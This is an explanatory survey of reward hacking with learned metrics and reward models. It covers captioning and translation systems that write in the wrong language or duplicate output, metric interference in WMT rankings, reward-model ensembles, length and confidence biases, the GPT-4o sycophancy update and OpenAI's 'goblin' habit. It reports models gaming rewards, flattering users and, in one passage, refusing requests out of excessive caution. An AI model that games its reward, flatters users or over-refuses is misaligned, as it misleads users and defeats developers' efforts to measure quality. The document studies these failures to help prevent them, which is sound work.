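The researchers patched the reward with a grammar score. They damaged reference captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, then trained a small network on top of CLIP's text embedding to estimate the probability g that a caption was undamaged. The new reward was 2 · CLIPScore + g. Unlike the similar detector for audio captions, this one was used in the reward during training, and the published examples no longer contain repetition or stray words. The patch also reduced the gain in CLIPScore by about two-thirds.

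Human evaluators compared captions for 50 images. They preferred the patched system to the CIDEr-trained one 51.0% of the time and the CIDEr-trained one 30.8% of the time, and the rest were ties. The patched system's margin over the conventionally trained system was smaller, 49.0% to 41.8%, and the two were level on relations between objects. The evaluators never saw captions from a system trained on CLIPScore alone, so the evidence that the patch removed the exploit comes from the examples and the recovery in reference-based scores. Nobody counted invented objects, which a reward for distinctive detail might encourage.

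### Learned metrics as rewards for language models

By 2025, researchers were using reinforcement learning to train large language models to translate, often with a learned metric as the reward. *R1-T1* (2025) used COMET and warned that the metric's continuous scores could make training unstable. Many such projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several translations of each sentence and rewards those that score above the group's average.

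Models often exploited learned metrics by writing in the wrong language. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes training a Llama model to translate English into Chinese with two rewards, BLEURT and a score called TRank. After ordinary GRPO, 68.7% of the model's output was not in Chinese. This fell to 1.2% when TRank included a large penalty for any output that a language detector identified as another language.

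In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem across 101 languages. They had no reference translations for training, so they used MetricX without references. In their English-to-Chinese example, MetricX deducted only 2.4 of 25 possible points for a Korean translation and 3.1 for an English paraphrase of the source. When they trained the model LLaMAX on MetricX alone, 92% of its output was in the wrong language, despite a small KL penalty.

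A much smaller model learned another exploit, which was to write its translation twice. MetricX accepts an optional reference in its input, and it apparently treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. In preliminary experiments, all of this model's outputs took that form. The larger models did not do this.

Liu and colleagues patched the reward in stages, first giving any translation in the wrong language the minimum score of −25, then adding up to 20 points for word alignment, which measures how many words in the source and the translation have a counterpart in the other. The table shows the results for LLaMAX. SpBLEU is BLEU computed on word fragments, and xCOMET is a successor to COMET. Both scores are averages for translation into seven languages, and the researchers gave wrong-language output the minimum xCOMET score.

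| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 83.0 | 18.8 | 69.5 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40.0 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 13.7 | 73.0 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65.2 | 20.9 | 72.4 |
| Human references | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

The language check closed the largest loophole, but spBLEU stayed well below its starting value while xCOMET rose above its own. Liu and colleagues attribute this to over-translation, meaning the model adds content that is not in the source. One exploit seems to have replaced another, although the evidence from output length is inconclusive because the model's output was even longer before training.

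Word alignment brought the length close to that of the references and raised spBLEU above its starting value. But a word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself, so the reward could encourage translations that mix two languages, and the language detector often missed these. The researchers added a second detector that removes the foreign passages before scoring. On a separate validation set, raising the alignment term's maximum weight from 20 to 25 points lowered spBLEU from 19.7 to 16.7 and worsened the scores on both neural metrics.

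Human evaluators preferred the final version to the original model in 42% of comparisons for Azerbaijani to Portuguese and 51% for English to Kannada. They preferred the original in 24% and 10%, respectively. They did not rate the intermediate versions, so spBLEU is the main evidence for what each patch contributed.

A reward model trained specifically to judge translations can also miss added content. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one for Chinese-to-English video subtitles by teaching it to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those of the smaller model they wanted to improve. It picked GPT-4o's translation in 99.5% of pairs. During GRPO training, its scores kept rising, but GPT-4o's own ratings of the translations improved and then worsened, and the model began adding sentences that were not in the source. The average length of the translations was not unusual. Li and colleagues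 responded by repeatedly retraining the reward model on the translator's current output.

Google trained its open translation models using MetricX and four other scores, including a general reward model and a judge of naturalness. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the largest model's MetricX scores improved for all 55 language pairs tested. Professional translators then marked errors in ten pairs, and found fewer than in the original Gemma 3 model's output for seven pairs and about the same number for two. One of those two was English to German, where the MetricX error score had fallen from 1.63 to 1.19 on a different test set.

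Japanese-to-English translation got worse, as the translators' error score rose from 11.6 to 13.4. Mistranslated names caused the increase, while other kinds of error became less common. This resembles the weakness that Amrhein and Sennrich found in COMET, but the reward may not be responsible. Before reinforcement learning, Google had also trained the model on Gemini translations that MetricX had helped select, and the report does not separate the effects of the two stages.

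## Optimising several scores at once

When Google trained its translation models on five scores together, mistranslated names became more common in Japanese-to-English output. Developers combine scores in the hope that if one overrates a bad text, the others will rate it correctly. The experiments suggest that a second score removes an exploit if it heavily penalises that kind of text. An exploit survives if the other scores are insensitive to the fault or also overrate the text, and optimisation can then move the system towards it.

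### When an exploit survives

Researchers call a group of scorers an ensemble when they combine its scores into one. The simplest way is a weighted sum. Suppose that replacing a good text with an exploit changes the score from scorer i by Δᵢ, and that this scorer has weight wᵢ. The exploit wins if

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₖΔₖ > 0

A large gain on one score can therefore make up for losses on the others. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. CIDEr supplied about five-sixths of the SPIDEr total because its scale is larger.

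Taking the minimum prevents such trades, because a text's overall score is then its lowest one. The table compares the average and the minimum of invented scores from two metrics.

| Output | Metric A | Metric B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good translation | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Nonsense that only A overrates | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Bad translation that B penalises lightly | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.55 |
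| Excellent translation that B underrates | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.60 |
| Bad translation that both overrate | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.85 |

Averaging is enough to reject the nonsense, but it ranks the lightly penalised bad translation above the good one. Taking the minimum corrects this but overcorrects elsewhere, ranking the excellent translation below the good one. Neither rule helps when both metrics score the same bad translation above the good one, because any rule that rewards higher scores will then prefer the bad translation.

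Adding more scorers has limited value if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of k scorers has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² · (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With ρ = 0.5, five scorers reduce the variance by 40%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by only 50%. This calculation overstates the benefit for a trained policy, because it describes typical texts, while optimisation pushes the policy towards the texts on which the shared error is largest.

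### Training on two translation metrics

Yan and colleagues tested ensembles on the English-to-German system that had produced the same hotel review hundreds of times when they trained it on BLEURT alone. They trained it again on BLEURT combined with BERTScore, and then on BLEURT combined with COMET. To detect repeated sentences, they calculated the entropy of the output:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the outputs that consist of sentence i. Entropy is low when a few sentences make up much of the output.

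| Source of the translations | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Human references | 11.55 |
| Training on BLEURT | 6.58 |
| Training on BLEURT and BERTScore | 11.55 |
| Training on BLEURT and COMET | 11.55 |

The test set has 3,003 sentences, so the highest possible entropy is log₂ 3003, or about 11.55. Both ensembles reached it, which means the system wrote a different translation for almost every sentence.

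A simple combination was enough because the original failure was so large. When the system was optimised for BLEURT alone, its BERTScore and COMET scores both fell so far that either drop would easily outweigh what it gained on BLEURT by writing the hotel review. BERTScore and BLEURT both build on BERT, and their scores had a correlation of 0.82 for translation out of English. They still scored the review very differently, so related metrics do not necessarily share every weakness.

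Training on BLEURT and BERTScore also raised COMET and UniTE considerably, though neither was in the reward. Training on BLEURT and COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5% and kept the simpler metrics steady, whereas training on COMET alone had lowered BLEU.

These results show that the ensembles removed the hotel review, but they are weaker evidence that the translations were good. No human rated them, and UniTE is too closely related to COMET to be an independent check on the run that included COMET. The entropy figure counts only exact repetition, so a system could insert the same stock phrase into every translation and still reach the maximum. These checks would also miss a defect shared by both metrics in an ensemble. For example, if both penalised wrong numbers too lightly, as COMET does, a system trained on them could get more numbers wrong.

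### Selecting translations with many metrics

People have rated outputs selected with ensembles of metrics. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag used Gemini 1.0 Pro to generate 128 candidate translations of each text, in 14 language pairs. They selected one candidate with each of many metrics and compared it with the greedy translation, made by taking the most likely word at each step. The table shows the average scores when they selected with MetricX.

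| Score | Greedy translation | Selected with MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 18.1 |

A developer who used XCOMET or CometKiwi as a held-out judge would have seen a clear improvement. But the human raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs and generally found no improvement. In four cases, including MetricX for Chinese to English, they found the selected translations significantly worse, even though other neural metrics had shown a significant improvement.

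As a patch, the researchers ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. This puts all the metrics on the same scale and limits the damage any one of them can do, because a very high score counts only as a first place. The most successful ensemble combined neural metrics with word-matching ones such as BLEU. Its translations had significantly fewer errors than the greedy ones (p < 0.001), and it came first in five of the six language pairs.

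In one example, a Chinese customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies, "not yet, can ship in the afternoon". MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 scored that translation well below the greedy one, and the broad ensemble chose an accurate translation. An ensemble of only MetricX and XCOMET-XXL would have chosen the inaccurate one, whether it averaged their scores or took the minimum.

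The researchers suggest that selecting translations with one metric makes them more fluent but less accurate. MetricX compares each candidate with the other candidates and does not use the source text, so a translation with a fluent mistake that many candidates share can score well. The next table gives the accuracy errors that raters found in Chinese-to-English translations, in weighted points per passage. The "MetricX pair" first narrows the candidates to 32 with the version of MetricX that needs no reference, then selects among those with the ordinary version.

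| Type of text | Greedy | MetricX | MetricX pair | Broad ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 3.03 | 3.21 | 3.39 | 3.21 |
| User reviews | 1.23 | 2.36 | 1.99 | 1.35 |
| Manuals | 1.38 | 2.19 | 1.85 | 0.96 |

The broad ensemble prevented most or all of the loss in accuracy for reviews and manuals, while the pair of closely related metrics prevented much less. Neither ensemble helped for news. The samples for each type of text are small, and only one person rated each passage.

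The researchers also tried choosing the candidate whose worst rank was best, the equivalent of taking the minimum score, but they did not have people rate the results. Selection is also an easier test than training, as the contrasting results for BLEURT showed.

### Metric interference

Ensembles can also be used to evaluate text, but they are unreliable if one of their metrics, or a closely related one, helped to produce it. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this metric interference. It is direct when a metric selects the outputs it later grades, and indirect when the metric influenced the system's training.

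They measured direct interference by having the translation model Tower-v2 write 20 candidates for each text and selecting one with COMET or BLEURT. These were the results for English to Chinese (chrF counts shared character sequences):

| Selection method | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
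| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

An earlier study of score differences and human preferences found that a gain of more than one COMET point normally means people will prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues consider that far too optimistic when COMET has selected the text, because selection changes how COMET relates to other measures. For about a third of the translations, COMET rose while chrF fell. They found a similar distortion when they compared COMET scores with human ratings from the 2024 WMT competition (WMT24).

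AI judges caused the same problem. When the researchers selected Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2, a language model trained to grade text, the average Prometheus 2 grade rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78. Interference was milder when they used a metric only to choose 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million. Each metric still favoured models trained on examples that it or a related metric had chosen, but most metrics scored models trained on filtered data above those trained on a random sample.

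At WMT24, a version of Tower-v2 that selected its translations with COMET ranked first by automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but human evaluation did not confirm that result. Pombal and colleagues used this case to test the usual remedy of evaluating with a different metric or an average of several. The table shows how closely each metric or average agreed with human judgments when comparing Tower-v2 with other systems. Agreement is measured by soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 if a metric ranks every pair of systems as people do, and with the same confidence.

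| Judge | All comparisons | Comparisons with the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, which had selected the translations | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| Average of four metrics other than COMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| COMET after correction | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Neither the average nor any other metric did better than COMET. XCOMET and MetricX resemble COMET too closely to be independent. ChrF is less similar but much worse at judging good translations.

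The correction in the last row is MintAdjust, the researchers' own patch. It uses greedy translations, which were not selected using COMET, to learn how COMET scores normally relate to those of the other metrics. It then uses that relationship to estimate the score COMET would normally have given a selected translation. The improvement was less than 0.01.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) warned that its automatic ranking might be biased towards systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. The organisers had tried to reduce the risk of relying on any one type of metric by combining five scorers: MetricX, XCOMET, CometKiwi, and two language models acting as judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. For each scorer, they subtracted the median score and divided by the distance between the best score and the 25th percentile,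 so that a few very bad systems would not compress the differences between the good ones. They then averaged the five results with equal weight.

Tencent's entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in all but one of the language pairs in this automatic ranking. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human evaluators placed it considerably lower than the best systems. Its best result with them was a tie for first to third place, in English to Korean. It was still a strong system and the leading entry among open models with up to 20 billion parameters, but the automatic ranking exaggerated its quality relative to systems such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 14 language pairs in the human evaluation.

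Interference is a plausible cause. Tencent cites the first places in its *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), which describes a reward that includes XCOMET and a language model judge with a prompt adapted from GEMBA. The organisers' two judges also used a version of GEMBA, and Kocmi and colleagues note that some participants had trained directly on GEMBA. But Kocmi and colleagues list preference tuning rather than reinforcement learning for Shy-hunyuan-MT, so Tencent may have trained its entry differently. Tencent also filtered training data with CometKiwi and GEMBA, which would be indirect interference.

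The five scorers often disagreed. For 24% of the translated paragraphs, the highest and lowest rankings of the translation were at least 60% of the field apart. Scorers in an ensemble can therefore disagree about individual paragraphs and still share a bias towards one system.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) follows a more careful procedure. It uses one version of CometKiwi only to select translations, then evaluates them with five other metrics and, for English to Japanese, human ratings. The human ratings are the most valuable check because XCOMET, one of the five metrics, belongs to the same family as CometKiwi. For the 2026 competition, the WMT organisers planned to have people evaluate every entry except obviously bad ones, instead of using automatic scores to choose which entries people would see.

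### Ensembles of reward models

Developers have more control over reward models than over published metrics, because they can train several on the same preference data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five that differed only in their random seeds, which affect the starting weights and the order of the training data. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They tested two cautious ways of combining the scores. One takes the minimum. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

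R = mean(r₁ … r₅) − λ · variance(r₁ … r₅)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In best-of-n selection, these rules practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved the final gold score by up to 70% compared with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. The results held when the researchers deliberately corrupted 25% of the preference labels.

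This setup favours ensembles. Random differences between reward models make their scores disagree, which the minimum and the variance penalty can detect. Corrupting labels at random also produces errors that tend to differ between models. But if human labellers consistently choose confident answers over correct ones, all five reward models will learn to reward confidence, and their scores will vary little. The experiment could not reveal such an error because it treated the gold model's judgement as correct.

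*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found errors of this kind and concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". It compared ensembles whose members differed only in the seed used for the final preference training with ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. Reward models that were about equally accurate on ordinary test data gave very different scores to an optimised policy's output. Both types of ensemble generalised better than single reward models, and those with separately pretrained members generalised best.

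Some exploits survived in every ensemble because its reward models shared the same errors. Policies trained to be helpful wrote more of their answers as lists. Policies trained to summarise Reddit posts copied more of the source, and those trained for factual accuracy on news wrote shorter summaries with fewer specific figures. Leaving out figures is an effective way to avoid factual errors, so reward models trained on the same labels are likely to reward it even when their seeds differ.

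Some developers use an ensemble of similar reward models to measure one quality more reliably. Others combine scores that measure different qualities, as SPIDEr did. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this second approach in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained the small language model GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, rewarding it with METEOR and a score for whether the reply had the right intent, such as asking a question. They evaluated the results with other automatic metrics.

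Both scores were useful up to a point, after which raising them further lowered the judge's score. Because the two scores were correlated, that point for one depended on the level of the other, so a developer couldn't find a safe limit for each separately and then add the scores. The patch was to treat the limits as constraints. During training, an algorithm adjusts each score's weight, reducing the pressure to increase a score as it approaches its limit. This gave better results on the judge than fixed weights did. Finding the limits requires a trustworthy judge, and here the judge was itself a combination of metrics, with no human ratings.

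Commercial translation models now use composite rewards, and the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* gives a reason for each part. XCOMET and the language model judge, DeepSeek-V3, assess overall quality. Tencent added a score for matching important terms in the reference because XCOMET may overlook specialised vocabulary. It also added a repetition penalty after finding that models tended to repeat themselves late in reinforcement learning and that training could then collapse. The report leaves unclear whether both quality scores were already in use at that stage. If they were, they did not prevent an exploit that a simple pattern detector can catch.

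For its next translation model, Tencent replaced the single overall quality score with separate scores for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness, according to the *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025). This makes the reward more detailed, but one language model assigns all four scores, so an error it misses, such as a mistranslated name in a language it handles poorly, can go unpenalised in all four.

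### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI's best-known failure with combined rewards began when it tried to make more use of what users liked. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

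OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update it examines added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

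A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's advantage is

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

A flattering answer scores 0.1 lower than a frank one when w = 0.3, but 0.2 higher when w = 0.4. Under the formula for the optimal policy, with β = 0.1, this increase in w multiplies the odds of a flattering answer over a frank one by about 20. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights, but the example shows how adding a score can bring back an exploit that an existing score had been suppressing, even if the developer leaves the existing score in place.

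OpenAI's checks before release failed partly for the same reason as the competition rankings. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one measure, and the update had added the same kind of signal to the reward. If users tend to rate agreeable answers highly, that bias affects both the training and the test. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the numbers. None of its release tests measured sycophancy.

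OpenAI responded mainly with better checks. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and committed to blocking a release on the basis of experts' concerns even when user trials look good. In its first account, it also promised changes to training and the system prompt to steer the model away from sycophancy. Neither account gives measurements from a retrained model, so they don't show whether a different combination of rewards removed the problem.

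### Goblins and the "Nerdy" reward

A reward for a single personality led to a less harmful exploit. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company looked for verbal tics and found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52%. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as frequent in its answers as in others. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets researchers checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same task without either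 word.

The other rewards evidently did not penalise creature metaphors enough to offset this preference. A single "little goblin" does not make an answer incorrect, unsafe or unhelpful, so there was little for them to penalise. The problem appears only when thousands of answers use the same joke, and a score for one answer at a time cannot measure it. The same was true of the loss of variety in captions. An exploit can survive in a weighted sum if it raises one score even slightly and does not lower the others.

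OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in use, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions as in answers written with them. The company also found many examples containing the two words in the data for a later stage of conventional training. That data can include answers that earlier models wrote, so the next model can learn by imitation a habit that an earlier one learned from a single reward.

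OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before researchers found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

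## Subtracting a known bias from a reward model

OpenAI could switch off the reward that favoured goblins because it was a separate term. Most biases are harder to remove because they are part of a single trained network that is also used to score answer quality. The most common patch is to find a feature that the reward model overrates, such as length, and subtract its contribution to the score. BLEU and CIDEr-D also have length penalties, but their designers knew exactly how each formula treated length, whereas developers of a reward model have to estimate how length affects its scores.

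### Features that reward models overrate

The best-known bias is towards length. According to figures that Lamparth and colleagues collected, an AI annotator told to prefer longer responses matched about 57% of human choices in two large preference datasets. A reward model trained on such data learns to reward length itself. Some of that reward is justified, because longer answers often contain more useful information.

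Reward models can also be biased towards formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models favoured lists, bold text, links and emojis. Biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to give a reward model a strong preference of this kind, which best-of-n selection exploited. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can identify the better response regardless of length and formatting, the top-ranked model did so 89.0% of the time when style favoured that response, but only 46.6% when style favoured the worse one.

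Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five open reward models for biases. Four were recent and highly ranked, and one was an older model built on the language model DeBERTa. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer had this hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list, and text that resembled the output of particular language models.

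To test for sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the best reward model sided with the user 24% of the time, compared with 58% for another recent model and 63% for the older one.

### Subtracting length from the score

A length penalty leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. The version that Lamparth and colleagues tested is

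r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · n(y) / 100

where n(y) is the number of tokens in the response and λ is the cost of every 100 tokens. Suppose one response scores 12 and has 150 tokens, and another scores 10 and has 120. With λ = 4, the scores become 6.0 and 5.2, so the longer response still wins. With λ = 8, they become 0 and 0.4, and the shorter one wins.

Developers can choose λ by trial and error or estimate it from an audit set. To estimate it, they measure several features of each text, such as length and confidence, and find the weighted sum of features that best predicts the reward. They use the fitted weight on length as λ and subtract λ times length from the reward. Repeating the fit on the same audit set will then always give length a weight of exactly zero, regardless of how the patch affects a policy.

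### Projecting a direction out of the network

Fein and colleagues instead changed the reward model's internal representation of the text. A reward model first converts a response into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, and its output layer turns this into the score. The method has four steps:

1. Collect contrasting examples. For length, these were concise and verbose correct answers to the same school maths questions.
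2. Average the hidden states of the verbose answers, subtract the average for the concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents verbosity.
3. For each new response with hidden state h, remove the part that lies along that direction: h′ = h − α(pᵀh)p. With α = 1, the whole of it goes.
4. Let the output layer score h′ instead of h.

In a toy example, each hidden state has only two numbers. The output layer multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 1, and the verbosity direction lies along the first. The states (3, 4) and (1, 4) score 5.5 and 4.5. The projection turns both into (0, 4), which scores 4, so a difference in verbosity alone no longer changes the score.

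The projection needs no formula for the relation between length and reward, and it works on a reward model that is already trained. But it also removes any useful information the network stores along the same direction.

### An illustration with two features

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a policy's responses vary in length and expressed confidence. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because hedging takes extra words. The reward model gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, and β is 1.

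For such a policy, the formula for the optimal policy has a simple consequence. Optimisation moves the average of each feature by

shift = Σw / β

where w is the list of reward weights and Σ is the table of variances and covariances. Each feature moves because of its own weight and because of the weights on features that vary with it.

| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
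| Original | 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 |
| Length weight removed | −0.25 | +0.5 |

The original reward model already gave confident answers higher scores, but the policy did not become more confident because the reward for long, hedged answers cancelled the effect. Once the weight on length is removed, nothing offsets the reward for confidence. Answers even become shorter than they were at the start, although the patched reward does not depend on length, because confident answers tend to be short. A developer who measured only length would conclude that the patch had worked.

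### A length penalty that cost accuracy

A similar pattern appeared when Lamparth and colleagues showed that a length penalty can make a chatbot less accurate. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO for 600 steps, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork family. They repeated the training four times at each of three penalty levels. They tested the models on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on TriviaQA, where the models had to write their own answers to factual questions and state the probability that each answer was right.

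| Measure | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

(Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.)

The model trained without a penalty was about as accurate and well calibrated as the model before training, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the penalized model's decline. The penalized model's stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. In a separate test, the researchers challenged the model's answers and found no clear change in how often it gave in.

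They attribute the result to the reward model's bias against hedging. A length penalty also discourages hedges, so dropping them raises the policy's reward in two ways. However, they did not test whether the reward model rewarded the trained policy's confidence. The rise in stated confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy, and the experiment does not show that the rise caused the loss. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance.

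How we classify the outcome depends on how we measure quality. Lamparth and colleagues treated TriviaQA accuracy as true quality, and by that measure the outcome is a harmful moved exploit. With MMLU, they would have found no loss. Nobody rated the shortened replies to ordinary prompts.

Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three other language models, and a different exploit survived. GPT-4's ratings of the output still declined late in training, and the models had begun refusing requests out of excessive caution. The paper gives examples of these refusals but does not count them or compare them with the results of unpenalised training.

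The pressure could move to many features. Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 candidates on the same Skywork reward model. It favoured 10 that a strong AI judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation attributed to a named official.

### Why a fixed audit set cannot settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues prove in their first theorem that no check on a fixed audit set can reliably distinguish the outcomes of a patch, even if it uses the old score, the patched score, every measured feature and the true quality of each text.

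The proof keeps the reward model, patch and audit set fixed and varies only the policy that training starts from. To show how this works, we can add true quality to the illustration as a third feature, with a reward weight of 1 and no correlation with confidence. Removing the length weight then changes the average of each other feature by the negative of its correlation with length. The table shows four starting policies.

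| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Exploit removed |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Mixed case |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Exploit moved |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length helps if a policy's long answers are mostly padding, but hurts if they are long because they are thorough. The audit set contains the same texts and scores in all four cases, so the developer cannot use it to tell which kind of policy they have.

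The theorem proves that audit scores can mislead, but not that they usually do. Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with increasing amounts of label noise, then optimised policies against each one. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench had a rank correlation with policy quality, as judged by other reward models, of 0.75 under best-of-n selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Audit scores are therefore informative, at least when the reward models differ greatly in quality, but they are less useful for judging a patch that targets a single feature.

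Changing the audit set can also change the patch. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, the reward depended on length and its square. Shifting the average length of the audit texts changed the estimated weight on length from 1.0 to −1.4. With the same reward model and starting policy, subtracting the first estimate lowered quality and subtracting the second raised it.

The second theorem is that a developer can identify the outcome by comparing what policies write after being optimised against the old score with what they write after being optimised against the patched score. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by this comparison.

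Getting the measurements is much harder because the developer needs a trustworthy judge of true quality and a list of features to track. An exploit can always move to a feature that is not on the list. The method also compares averages, so it misses cases where some answers become much more confident and others less. At best, it can show that no exploit has moved to another feature on the list. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing each patch with two starting models of different origins.

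### What projection removed

Fein and colleagues tested their length projection on triplets of answers to maths questions: a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to about 480 words. A reward model without a length bias would prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often. The older DeBERTa model strongly favoured the padded answers. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise incorrect answer to a padded correct one.

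The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected the reward models themselves. But the direction of the bias depends on the texts being scored. One of the newer Skywork models still gave somewhat higher scores to longer responses on RewardBench2, a broader set of prompts.

The projection reduced both kinds of length bias. It lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, within the 5-point loss the researchers had allowed. That allowance is generous, since only about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

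Removing a bias towards confidence required more care. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to answers and checked whether the reward model preferred high confidence mainly when the answer was correct. The table gives the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness at different projection strengths.

| Reward model | No projection | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
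|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
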